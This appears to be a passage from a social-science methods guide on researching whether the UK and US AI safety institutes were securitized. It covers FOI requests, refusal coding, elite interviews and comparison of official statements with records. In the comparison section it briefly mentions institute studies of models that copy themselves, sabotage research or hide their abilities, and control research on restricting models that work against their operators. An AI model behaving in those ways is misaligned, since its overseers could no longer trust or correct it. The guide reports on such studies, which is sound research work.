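In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Feathers (2024) asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The request covered all such records up to the date NIST processed it. Feathers also asked NIST to state the legal basis for anything it withheld, which is useful to a researcher who wants to code refusals. NIST released a first batch of documents, and the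 public archive MuckRock lists the request as completed.

Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained certain words, such as "misinformation". Keywords make a search easier for officials, but the results can't show how much of the correspondence was about the subject, because messages without the words are missing. A researcher who asked only for emails containing "national security" would have the same problem. Requesting and coding every agenda of one regular meeting would give the share about national security, which could be compared over time.

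Official announcements can help a researcher identify records to request. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* names the agency's 2024 memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher could ask for both memoranda and any later versions, then compare who was entitled to see the test results under each. NIST might remove commercial details, but American law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

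### What officials can withhold

| Reason | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Security | section 23 (security bodies), section 24 (national security) | Exemption 1 (classified records), Exemption 3 (secrecy under another law) |
| Business | section 43 (commercial interests) | Exemption 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) |
| Internal debate | section 35 (policy formation) | Exemption 5 (deliberative records, among others) |
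| Unfinished research | section 22A | no separate exemption |
| Privacy | section 40 | Exemption 6 |

Section 23 exempts information that came from a listed security body, even indirectly, or that relates to one. The list includes GCHQ but not UK AISI. Officials don't have to weigh the public interest or show that release would cause harm, so they can withhold a harmless meeting agenda if GCHQ wrote it. A section 23 refusal is therefore evidence of contact with a security body, but little evidence of how sensitive the record is. Section 24 exempts other information that officials need to withhold to safeguard national security, but they must weigh the public interest first.

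The commercial exemptions matter because AI testers handle companies' unreleased models. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use by ruling that agencies need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if a company keeps it private and gave it to the government on a promise of secrecy. CAISI's confidential exchanges with developers fit that description well.

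Policy papers are also hard to get, but once ministers have made a decision, officials can't use the policy-formation exemption in section 35 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act to withhold the statistics behind it. A researcher who wants to know why ministers moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office might therefore obtain a table of statistics comparing the options, even if the advice stays secret.

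Section 22A applies to research that officials still plan to publish, if early release would be likely to harm the project, its participants or the authority. UK AISI could cite it to withhold an unfinished evaluation on any subject, including chatbots' effects on wellbeing, so a refusal on this ground isn't a sign that the work is being treated as a security matter.

Hickok argues that the June 2026 order leaves no way to obtain the government's classified benchmark or its results through FOI requests. That is probably true of the benchmark itself. But classifying a benchmark doesn't automatically classify every email or meeting about it, and the Treasury and CISA, which helped to develop it, may hold unclassified papers such as meeting schedules. Requests to the NSA are less likely to succeed, because a separate law lets the agency withhold information about its own activities.

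### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

A requester can still learn from an ordinary refusal that a record exists. For example, DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request for ministers' exchanges with ChatGPT confirmed that the department held the information but was withholding it.

Sometimes confirming that a record exists would reveal the secret. Suppose someone asks for GCHQ's warnings to UK AISI about a particular model. Answering "yes, but we can't release them" would reveal that GCHQ had found a problem, and answering "no" would reveal that it hadn't warned AISI. In such cases, British law allows officials to "neither confirm nor deny" that they hold the information. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

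When officials reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists, the reply doesn't show that there is one. They have to give the same reply when there is no record, since otherwise it would reveal that one exists. Coders should put these replies in their own category and never count them as evidence of a record.

### Using refusals as data

A British refusal notice must name the exemption and usually explain why it applies. American agencies must also give reasons for refusing a request. Over several years, these notices form a dated record of how officials justify secrecy. If officials once withheld test results to protect a company and now withhold similar results to protect national security, their handling of the work may have changed.

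A refusal can show that a government treats a system as a security matter. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a 2018 request in Spain for the source code of a program that decided who got help with electricity bills. The government refused on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. A researcher who recorded only the final outcome would miss the seven years in which the government treated welfare software as a security matter.

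Coders should therefore record both the first reply and the final outcome. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) is about a request for information on the 2024 general election. The department initially refused two parts on national security grounds, but released more information during the ICO's investigation. The ICO did not uphold the complaint about the information still withheld.

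Kevin Walby and Mike Larsen argued in a 2012 article on freedom-of-information requests in social science that researchers who use them help to produce their own data, because what officials release depends partly on how they and the researcher negotiate. For example, if a researcher agrees to drop the sensitive parts of a question, officials have one less reason to cite national security. Researchers should therefore keep the letters and emails about each request.

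A change in the mix of requests can also create a trend, even if officials handle requests the same way as before. In this invented example, the national security columns show refusals on that ground, and all other refusals are on commercial grounds.

| Subject of request | Refusals, 2024 | National security, 2024 | Refusals, 2026 | National security, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
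| Cyber tests | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| **Total** | **50** | **10 (20%)** | **50** | **25 (50%)** |

The share of refusals on national security grounds rises from 20% to 50% because the public has started asking more about cyber tests. Officials handle each subject exactly as they did before. If each subject had made up half of the refusals in both years, the share would have been 35% both times.

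Leaving out successful requests causes a different error. Suppose an office refuses ten requests for commercial reasons and ten for national security. The next year it releases all its contracts, which ends the commercial refusals but leaves the ten for national security. The national security share of refusals rises from 50% to 100%, even though the office has become more open.

The best safeguard is to send the same few requests every six months, such as one for the minutes of a particular board and one for a list of completed evaluations. Officials can refuse a repeated request that arrives too soon after they complied with the last one, so each request should cover only the period since the previous one.

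Even identical requests can get different answers for reasons unrelated to AI:

- **A new department replies.** The Cabinet Office, with its national security staff, may be quicker than DSIT to cite security exemptions, whatever the subject.
- **The law changes.** The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that officials can combine the public-interest arguments for several exemptions. The ICO's *FOI guidance on the public interest test updated following Supreme Court ruling* came out in September 2026. Legal 500's *The FOIA Public Interest Test* (2026) expects the ruling to make withholding easier. It also gives officials a reason to cite national security as a second ground where commercial interests alone used to be enough.
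- **The whole government becomes more secretive.** Guido Fawkes' *Right to Know Whitehall Becomes Even More Secretive Under Labour* (2026), a post on a partisan blog that cites official statistics, puts DSIT's withholding rate at 31.7% in 2024 and 47.3% in 2025. But the rate rose in 17 of 21 departments.

Coders need to record every exemption in a notice, because officials often cite more than one. In the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2025), the department had withheld certain files under section 23 "or, in the alternative", section 24. The two can't apply to the same information, and by citing them as alternatives the department avoided revealing whether a security body was involved. A coder can't tell which one applies, so "23 or 24" needs its own code.

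Some of the data may already exist. In *IC-441651-G0M1* (2025), the ICO released figures on complaints about the Cabinet Office's use of sections 23 and 24 from January 2022 to August 2025. A similar request about DSIT would provide a baseline for the years when it ran the Institute.

### Other ways to get the information

Members of Parliament can use written questions to ask ministers for reasons as well as records, and they usually get an answer faster than an FOI requester would. But researchers have to persuade a member to ask, and the answer may contain little information. Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) reproduces a question about how many FOI requests the department had answered in each of the last five years. The minister replied in a week by giving the address of the published statistics.

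Select committees can press harder, because they can call ministers back and publish what they learn. In his letter about the renaming, Kyle told a committee chair that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The staffing request above could test that claim by showing whether the societal impacts team shrank afterward. In the United States, members of Congress get similar material by writing to agencies or sending follow-up questions after hearings.

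Auditors such as the UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office have the best access, because they can examine internal papers that an agency would withhold from the public. But they choose their own subjects or take them from legislators, and may not publish the one figure a researcher needs.

Researchers can also ask an office informally by email, which avoids a formal dispute and may be enough for a simple request. But Ben Worthy, Peter John and Matia Vannoni (2017) found in a field experiment with English parish councils that formal FOI requests worked better than informal ones.

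## Interviewing officials

Freedom-of-information laws cover only recorded information, and officials don't write everything down. A staffing table might show that UK AISI added four posts requiring a clearance, but there may be no record of the conversation in which a team leader asked for them. Interviews are most useful for learning how officials apply a written rule, why they created a post, and whom they consult before they release a test result.

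Political scientists call this elite interviewing, where "elite" means people with unusual influence over events or policies. *Elite interviewing as an in-betweener* points out that such people often have information that official sources lack. *Why do we speak to experts?* (2023) recommends interviewing them to learn how institutions make decisions. When Johansen and Kruck traced American control over military AI, they instead looked for officials' reasons in statements and documents. That method can't find reasons that nobody wanted to write down, such as a wish to keep work away from a rival agency.

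However, officials may not know their own reasons. In *The Logic of Practicality*, Pouliot (2008) argues that practices mostly come from inarticulate know-how, which makes the right thing to do seem obvious. A tester who has always sent cyber results to an intelligence agency first may never have considered doing anything else. If an interviewer asks her why, she may well think of a reason on the spot.

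*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with people who develop or reuse ways of attacking language models, and is more optimistic that interviews can show why people do things. The two views are compatible if the interviewer first establishes what someone did and then treats their stated reasons as claims to check. Asking about times when a routine broke down also helps, because people then had to explain rules they normally follow without comment. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may have been such a time, if new managers asked why the Institute worked the way it did.

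### The closest published studies

No published study appears to have interviewed staff of UK AISI or CAISI about whether their work has become a security matter. The study nearest in subject, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is about how to report test results. It includes interviews with 12 people at nine organizations, held between February and April 2026 (the abstract gives the number as ten). The interviewees were technical evaluators, AI engineers and people working on policy, in three regions of the world.

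Ten of the interviewees discussed the detail lost when a test result is reduced to a single score. Interviewees also distinguished information they needed in order to use a result from information that was nice to have. A study of securitization could draw a similar distinction by asking officials which objections would stop a report from being published and which would only delay it.

Research on counter-terrorism is the best guide to dealing with secretive organizations. *Secrecy Vignettes* (de Goede, 2020) describes a project that aimed to observe how a bank's staff look for transactions that might finance terrorism. De Goede's team met employees several times, over coffee or in meeting rooms, before the bank's lawyers called the researchers in. The researchers had prepared to talk about clients' privacy, but the lawyers were more worried about liability and asked what would happen if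 the study found, for example, that a department had too few staff.

An AI testing body might have a similar worry, since a finding that it had too few staff to test a model properly could embarrass it more than a minor leak would. Researchers should therefore ask what an organization is afraid of before they draft promises. De Goede describes this kind of access as "constant negotiations", a phrase from the political scientists Christian Bueger and Manuel Mireanu, because no single meeting settled it.

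### Choosing whom to interview

The records from earlier steps show which roles to interview. Job adverts name teams, contracts name the people who manage them, and executive orders name the officials whom others must consult. For a testing body, the interview list should include testers, whoever approves reports, policy staff, recruiters, and the people at other agencies who receive the results.

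The next step is to spread the interviews across those roles and across dates of service. This is a possible plan for 25 interviews about UK AISI.

| | Left before the renaming | Served before and after | Joined afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute: technical staff | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Institute: policy and operations | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Parent department | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security bodies that receive results | 1 | 2 | 1 |

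People in the middle column worked in both periods and can compare them from experience, so they get the most interviews. Those who left early can describe the old routine but may know the new one only from the news. Recent recruits can describe current work without comparing it with a past they might idealize.

*Exploring Elite Political Attitudes*, by Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman, describes a classic study that used such a design and had good access. In 1970, the researchers interviewed 126 administrators from 18 US federal agencies. They grouped administrators by position before choosing among them. The average was seven per agency, which is few for a large department but would be a sizable part of a unit with 40 staff.

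Most researchers of AI have to interview whoever agrees to talk. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at the company Irregular and at RAND invited 30 senior experts and interviewed five, including someone from the UK government. They found people through professional networks and by approaching organizations. A study that relies on personal contacts may get only one group of friends' account of the office unless it starts from several people who don't know each other well.

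### Six questions

An interview should start with questions about a particular week or document and leave questions about opinions until the end. Someone who has just said that AI is a national security issue will tend to describe her work in a way that fits that view. British officials may have to avoid giving opinions at all, because the Civil Service Management Code bars them from taking part in their official capacity in research about attitudes to policy, even anonymously.

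| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "This assessment of GLM-5.2 has the date July 8, and you released it on July 17. What happened to it in between?" | who reviews results, and whether security officials can block them |
| "Here is the advert for your post. Who asked for the post, and what couldn't the team do without it?" | whether new priorities, better models or a heavy workload led to it |
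| "Without telling me anything secret, what kind of material do you need your clearance for?" | whether the clearance is for intelligence, companies' secrets or neither |
| "Suppose a model did well on a hacking test. How would you decide which security marking to put on the report?" | how officials apply a written rule |
| "Please look at your calendar for the second week of January 2025 and the same week in 2026. What were you working on?" | whether the work changed along with the name |
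| "Do you think of your work as security work?" | whether the official's own description fits the earlier answers |

The first question is for CAISI, the fifth is for UK AISI, and the others would work at either. The fourth uses an invented case because a real one might be secret. It also partly avoids the problem Pouliot describes, since people can often show how they would handle a case even if they can't state the rule. A useful follow-up question is which mistakes newcomers make.

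### Watching officials at work

With observation, officials don't have to put their habits into words. Bosma, de Goede and Pallister-Wilkins (2020), in *Navigating secrecy in security research*, argue that scholars who see securitization as a dispersed practice need to spend long periods in the field. According to *Activating archives for the practice turn in International Relations* (2026), scholars of international practice tend to favor such ethnographic research. But a testing body that handles unreleased models has good reason to keep visitors out, so the realistic places to observe officials are mostly conferences, advisory committee meetings and legislative hearings.

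Even open events can be hard to follow. De Goede went to a terrorism financing trial in London, where the lawyers argued over documents she couldn't see, and she left with more questions than she had when she arrived.

People also speak differently in smaller groups. De Goede attended a think tank's seminar on terrorism financing with about 100 others, under a rule against disclosing what people said, and then a dinner for about 25. At dinner, guests acknowledged much more forcefully that privacy law made it hard for police and banks to share suspects' data. She also realized that the sponsor had recently bought a controversial software product and wanted to repair its reputation. Because her presence as a professor might help with that, she turned down the think tank's offer to pay for her flight. A researcher at an AI security conference should record who paid for the event, who attended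 each part, and what people said only in the smaller room.

### Four distortions and how to check for them

Current officials often repeat what their organization has already published. In the New York Times article on the Institute, Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, called AI's mimicry of human behavior a major fear. This is surprising from a former GCHQ official, and it counts a little against the idea that he turned the Institute toward intelligence work. But he was speaking on the record, and the Institute had published a study of chatbots' influence on political opinions the year before, so he may just have been promoting its research. The interviewer can bring a record that the organization's public statements don't account for, such as a job advert with a vetting requirement that the title doesn't suggest. If three interviewees use the same phrase from a press release,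 it should count as one statement.

Former staff can talk more freely, but some leave angry. Others leave for AI companies or consultancies that depend on the government's goodwill, and they may be too kind to it. It helps to compare the accounts of people who left after a dispute with those of people whose contracts ended. The interviewer can also ask each of them about something that can be checked in the records, such as the size of their team. A wrong answer is a reason to look for a second witness, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the account is wrong.

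Even honest officials can misremember. Someone who lived through the changes at CAISI in the summer of 2026 may remember 2025 as the time when security officials began to take over, because she now knows what came next. A dated email, agenda or calendar entry can correct this, but the interviewer should ask for her own recollection first, because seeing the document can change what she remembers.

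Officials who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Suppose a researcher invites 40 officials, ten accept, and eight of those ten (80%) say that an intelligence agency sees test results first. The share among all 40 could be anywhere from 20% (8/40), if none of the other 30 would have said the same, to 95% (38/40), if all of them would have. The researcher can narrow this range by sending the people who refused one short factual question. She should also compare the two groups' teams and dates of service, and report how many people refused in each cell of the sampling plan.

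Refusals can be informative too. Bosma and colleagues recommend recording which subjects officials will discuss, which they avoid and how long they take to reply. They add that the subjects officials find most sensitive aren't always the most interesting for research. Refusal rates should be compared with a baseline. Only five of the 30 experts invited for *AI Security Priorities* gave an interview, and not all of them worked for governments, so silence from 25 of 30 intelligence officials would be weak evidence of unusual secrecy.

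### Consent and anonymity in a small unit

Researchers often protect interviewees by describing them only in general terms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists interviewees by type of employer, kind of work and country, as in "works at a for-profit company on evaluation". Many people in the United States fit that description, but in an office of a few dozen people, a description like this can reveal who was interviewed.

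Suppose 40 people have worked in a unit. Ten of them tested models' knowledge of biology, four of those ten joined before the office changed its name, and one of the four has left. "A former biology tester who joined before the renaming" therefore identifies one person, though each detail seems harmless. A sensible rule is that all the details a publication gives about an interviewee, taken together, should fit at least five people. A quotation can also identify its source, for example if it describes a meeting that only three people attended. Interviewees should therefore see their quotations before publication and be able to withdraw them.

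A signed consent form can create a risk for interviewees because it links their names to the study. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explained how they would protect anonymity and then asked for verbal consent. De Goede found that some large organizations preferred not to draw up written agreements and left the terms of access vague. That may suit the organization's leaders, but it gives little protection to the employee who vouched for the researchers. Before the first question, each interviewee should know whether their employer has approved the interview, whether the researcher may quote them, and until what date they can change their mind.

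Researchers could avoid these negotiations by hiding that they are researchers, but Bosma and colleagues advise students against covert research for ethical and safety reasons. In a small unit, colleagues who trusted a covert researcher could also lose their jobs.

### Secrecy law and notes

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defense and intelligence. The rules are stricter for people who work for the intelligence agencies. A researcher who publishes protected information can also commit an offense. In the United States, the Espionage Act covers national defense information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees, including CAISI's testers, to reveal companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Many of these duties continue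 after an official leaves government.

The interviewer should begin by saying that she doesn't want any secret information, and should change the subject if the conversation gets close to it. De Goede warns that learning a secret makes the researcher partly responsible for keeping or disclosing it. Someone planning a series of such interviews should consult the university's lawyers first.

A promise of confidentiality may not protect interview notes from a court. In 2011 the US government, at Britain's request, subpoenaed interviews that Boston College had recorded with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland. The interviewers had promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died, but the courts ordered the college to hand some over. British universities are also subject to freedom-of-information requests, though exemptions for personal and confidential information would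 cover many interview notes.

Notes are therefore safest when they contain the least. *AI Security Priorities* made no recordings and relied on structured notes taken during and just after each conversation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* used recordings from Google's video service and transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper or Otter.AI. Whisper can run on the researcher's own computer, but Otter is an online service, which would be a poor choice for a conversation with a CAISI tester. Without a recording, a second coder can check only the interviewer's notes, not what the official said. If an interviewee agrees to be recorded, the researcher can transcribe the recording offline, delete the audio, and keep the list of names separate from the notes.

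### Unnamed officials in the press

Journalists sometimes reach sources whom researchers can't, but readers don't know who those sources are. The Associated Press's November story on CAISI, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), is a good one to practice on because its claims have different kinds of support.

The claim that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office comes from two former officials "with knowledge of the ongoing conversations". Since they had left the government, they may have heard about these conversations from a current employee. Their request for anonymity to protect current staff is consistent with that. Two accounts are much stronger evidence than one if the officials learned of the arrangement separately, but not if the same employee told them both.

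A calculation shows how much this matters. Let L be how many times likelier a source is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. With two independent sources,

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2$$

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 30% chance (odds of 0.43) before seeing the article and sets L at 4 for each source. One source raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. A second, independent source raises them to 6.86, or 87%. If the second source only repeats what the first one heard, the probability stays at 63%.

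The Associated Press article also says, without attribution, that CAISI has stopped publishing research, but CAISI's own publications are better evidence on that point. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says the administration is pushing to frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. Toh is named, but he is interpreting public appointments from outside the government, so his view is an argument about securitization rather than testimony about CAISI. The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions, which neither confirms nor refutes the unnamed officials' account.

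Checking a few details gives some idea of an article's accuracy. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Senator Budd had raised the matter in June. This small mistake doesn't concern the two officials, but it is a reason to check the article's other dates before putting them in a log.

An accurate news story can still leave out the practice a researcher wants to study. Bosma and colleagues describe how the New York Times revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was searching records of international bank transfers for terrorist financing. The European Central Bank and other insiders already knew about the program, and the article did not make clear how analysts used the data. The public first saw concrete examples five years later. Similarly, if CAISI's staff do report to the White House, a researcher would still need to find out whether anyone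 there has changed a test report.

The best confirmation of the Associated Press article would be a document, or a witness who was present and hadn't spoken to the reporter. Someone who interviews former CAISI officials may well meet one of the two who talked to the Associated Press, and asking that person to confirm the article would only produce the same testimony. It is better to ask each person how and when they learned of the arrangement, and to count accounts that trace back to the same colleague as one.

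## Comparing the records with official speech: the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers can compare the records they collect with officials' public statements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good case for this because ministers renamed it on a known date and made specific claims about what it would and wouldn't do. By then, the Institute had been publishing its plans and results for more than a year.

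### What ministers said in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the Institute would work on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organization. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

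Kyle said in the press release that the Institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he referred to a "renewed focus". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That July, DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025) again described a change, presenting the Institute as "relaunched" with a renewed focus on risks with security implications. At least one of these descriptions is wrong, because a focus that the Institute had always had would not need renewing.

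The announcement is at most a weak securitizing move. Kyle named a threat, people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", but he asked for no exceptional measures. The press release presents the change partly as a way to raise public confidence in AI so that the economy can grow.

The press release doesn't mention loss of control, but in his letter to the committee chair, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Someone who read only the press release would conclude that ministers had dropped the issue.

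### Plans and teams

The Institute's founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), already put both safety and security in scope. It argues that only governments can test for national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It gives four priorities for early tests: capabilities that help malicious people, societal impacts (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the Institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

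Two later documents describe how the Institute divided its work. AISI published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in 2024, a year before the renaming, and *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, less than three months after it.

| Subject | Workstreams, February 2024 | Teams, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | chemical and biological; cyber | dual-use science; cyber; criminal |
| Loss of control | autonomous systems | autonomous systems; control; alignment |
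| Social harms | societal impacts | societal resilience; human influence |
| Safeguards | safeguards | safeguard analysis |

The control team studies how to monitor and restrict a model that may be working against its operators, while the alignment team looks for ways to build models that don't try to work against them. "Dual-use science" covers research that can help or harm, mainly the old chemical and biological work. The agenda also includes two groups that work on testing methods.

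Loss of control grew from 20% of the workstreams (one of five) to 33% of the teams (three of nine). Misuse, the subject closest to the institute's new name, fell from 40% of the workstreams (two of five) to 33% of the teams (three of nine). These figures don't show how many people worked on each subject, because the teams could differ in size.

The Institute also changed its stated reasons for choosing research topics. In February 2024 it said it chose risks that were significant and plausible, and that it or its partners had the skills to test. In May 2025 its criteria included threats to national security. Some research on social harms now had a security purpose too. The human influence team, for example, planned to help colleagues understand how AI could manipulate people as part of a cyberattack.

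### What happened to the work on bias

Kyle's claim about the Institute's priorities is hardest to defend on bias. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, officials tested whether language models give teenagers different career advice depending on their sex and their parents' jobs. The model played the user's friend, as some apps do. When officials described a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

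The Institute also repeated an outside study of image generators, using newer models, and found that the prompt "a poor white person" sometimes still produced people with mostly non-white faces. It published both sets of results in the February 2024 document.

But that same document shows the Institute was already moving away from bias. It planned to build on the bias tests by focusing particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Its summary of the societal impacts workstream doesn't mention bias, though the adverts of June 2024 still offered work on unequal outcomes.

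Bias isn't among the six risk areas in the May 2025 agenda. The agenda still covers career advice, but the Institute had stopped asking whether a poorer teenager gets worse advice than a richer one. Its human influence team planned instead to test whether advice from AI improves or harms users' wellbeing.

Kyle told the committee that the department was handling bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge program and work on AI assurance, which checks that organizations adopt AI safely. His letter gives no staff numbers, funding amounts or dates for a transfer. If the department moved the work, its spending or staffing on those programs should have risen in 2025. An FOI request could establish whether either did.

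### Counting what the Institute published

UK AISI's list of blog posts runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and includes research summaries, test results, new tools and announcements. It has 25 posts from before the renaming and 72 from after. Some posts are undated, but their place in the list shows which period they belong to. The table below codes each post by its title and one-line summary. The codebook has no row for fraud or child abuse images, so the table needs extra rows for other crime and for general work on safeguards.

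| Main subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Cyber misuse | 1 (4%) | 8 (11%) |
| Chemical and biological misuse | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Other crime | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Safeguards | 1 (4%) | 6 (8%) |
| Social harms | 2 (8%) | 6 (8%) |
| Methods, announcements and mixed subjects | 19 (76%) | 29 (40%) |

Posts on loss of control include reports of tests of whether models copy themselves, sabotage research or hide their abilities. The Institute published such posts more than five times as often after the renaming as before, while its total output per month rose by about 75%. A second coder might classify two or three posts differently, such as an interview study on automating AI research, but the increase is too large for those posts to account for it.

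Whether the share of posts about social harms fell depends on which posts are counted. It stayed at 8% of all posts. But many early posts were about setting up the Institute, and without the bottom row, the share fell from 33% (two of six posts) to 14% (six of 43). Six early posts are too few for a reliable percentage, so the blog can't show whether social harms received less attention relative to other subjects. The number of posts about social harms did rise from two to six, and the later ones cover persuasion, chatbots' answers to voters' questions, and flattery.

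The institute may do more work on chemical and biological misuse than its few posts on the subject suggest, because the May 2025 agenda states that it leaves out the details of this research. Titles and summaries can also omit a subject. None of the 25 early ones mentions bias, although one of the posts links to the document with the career advice test.

All eight posts on cyber misuse came more than a year after the renaming. If the new name had caused the Institute to publish more about cyberattacks, some of these posts should have appeared in 2025.

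### Grants

In May 2024 ministers announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", which is about AI's effects on society as a whole. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* describes the program as a way to "broaden the Institute's remit". Until then, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the Institute had concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause harm by accident. Quinn, of the technology news site DIGIT, reported that the first phase would provide £4 million for about 20 projects, on subjects such as deepfakes, misinformation and AI failures in finance.

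The 20 grants belong mostly to the period before the renaming, although AISI announced the winners seven weeks after it, in April 2025, in *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Institute had designed the program in 2024, and the UK government had promised in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025. Coding the grants by their announcement date would therefore overstate the evidence that the renamed Institute still cared about social harms. No later post on the Institute's list announces a second phase, so it is unclear what became of the other £4.5 million.

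The Institute's largest grant program began after the renaming. According to AISI's *How to apply*, the Alignment Project opened on July 30, 2025, and by February 2026 it had more than £27 million for about 60 projects. That is almost seven times the amount in the first phase of the systemic grants. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of this funding to OpenAI, and other partners contributed too, so recording the full sum as government spending would overstate the government's share.

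The program also stopped growing. In a March 2026 copy of *Our priority research areas*, AISI told researchers that applications should reopen that summer. By August, it was telling them in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The program is described partly in security terms. One question on the March page is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". Yet the Institute ran an open competition for academics, took money from private companies and announced the results. A coder who judged the program by its vocabulary would call it securitized, but the second code, for handling, suggests that it was not.

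### Partners

The criminal misuse team is the clearest new link with a security department. According to DSIT's annual report, the team covers counterterrorism as well as fraud and has built partnerships with national security bodies. In one of the team's tests, described in the research agenda, staff wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without auditors noticing, and ran many variations on several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

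The defense partnership is harder to date. According to the February press release, the Institute "will" work with Dstl, which suggests a new partnership. In his letter ten days later, Kyle wrote that the Institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl. A written agreement between them, if one exists, would have a start date.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) describes this partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defense and national security. That claim goes beyond the documents. Kyle described the joint work as assessing models' scientific capabilities, which is different from helping the armed forces use them. But the laboratory does both kinds of research, so the concern is reasonable and the terms of the agreement are worth requesting.

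The Institute's relations with AI developers continued much as before. In late 2024, the Institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. After the renaming, the Institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership includes research on societal resilience, which suggests that the Institute still works on more than security.

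The February 2025 press release also announces an agreement with Anthropic. That agreement doesn't belong in the count, because the government's Sovereign AI unit made it and it is mainly about using AI in public services and science.

### Four possible results

Each strand of work falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the work changed and whether ministers changed what they said the Institute would do. The comparison covers roughly the year on either side of the renaming. If both changed, ministers announced a real change. If only the ministers' statements changed, the new name was a label for existing work. If only the work changed, a study of speeches would have missed it. In the fourth group, neither changed.

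| Strand of work | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | both changed | new team with the Home Office; first posts on these subjects |
| Bias and discrimination | both changed | tests published in 2024; missing from the 2025 agenda |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | only speech changed | ministers made it central, but it had been a priority since 2023 |
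| Loss of control and alignment | only work changed | one workstream became three teams; £27 million in grants |
| Persuasion, chatbot relationships and societal resilience | only work changed | one workstream became two teams; the announcement omits them |
| Testing models before release | neither changed | voluntary access from developers in both periods |
| Secrecy about test methods | neither changed | the Institute withheld details in 2024 and in 2025 |

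Work on loss of control therefore grew after a renaming that many people expected to sideline it. Some of this growth must have begun earlier. The Institute published a paper on controlling AI agents eight weeks after the announcement, and such research usually takes months. It had already announced a series of projects on loss of control in August 2024.

Two placements could change depending on the dates a study covers. Work on bias began to change before official speech about it did, so a study that began in mid-2024 might find that only the speech changed. A study that ended in October 2026 instead of early 2026 would move cyber misuse to "both changed" because of the posts published that year.

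### Testing the rival explanations

Relabeling explains the cyber, chemical and biological work well. The Institute covered these subjects both before and after its name changed, and its adverts kept much of their old wording. Relabeling can't explain the criminal misuse team or why bias disappeared as a subject.

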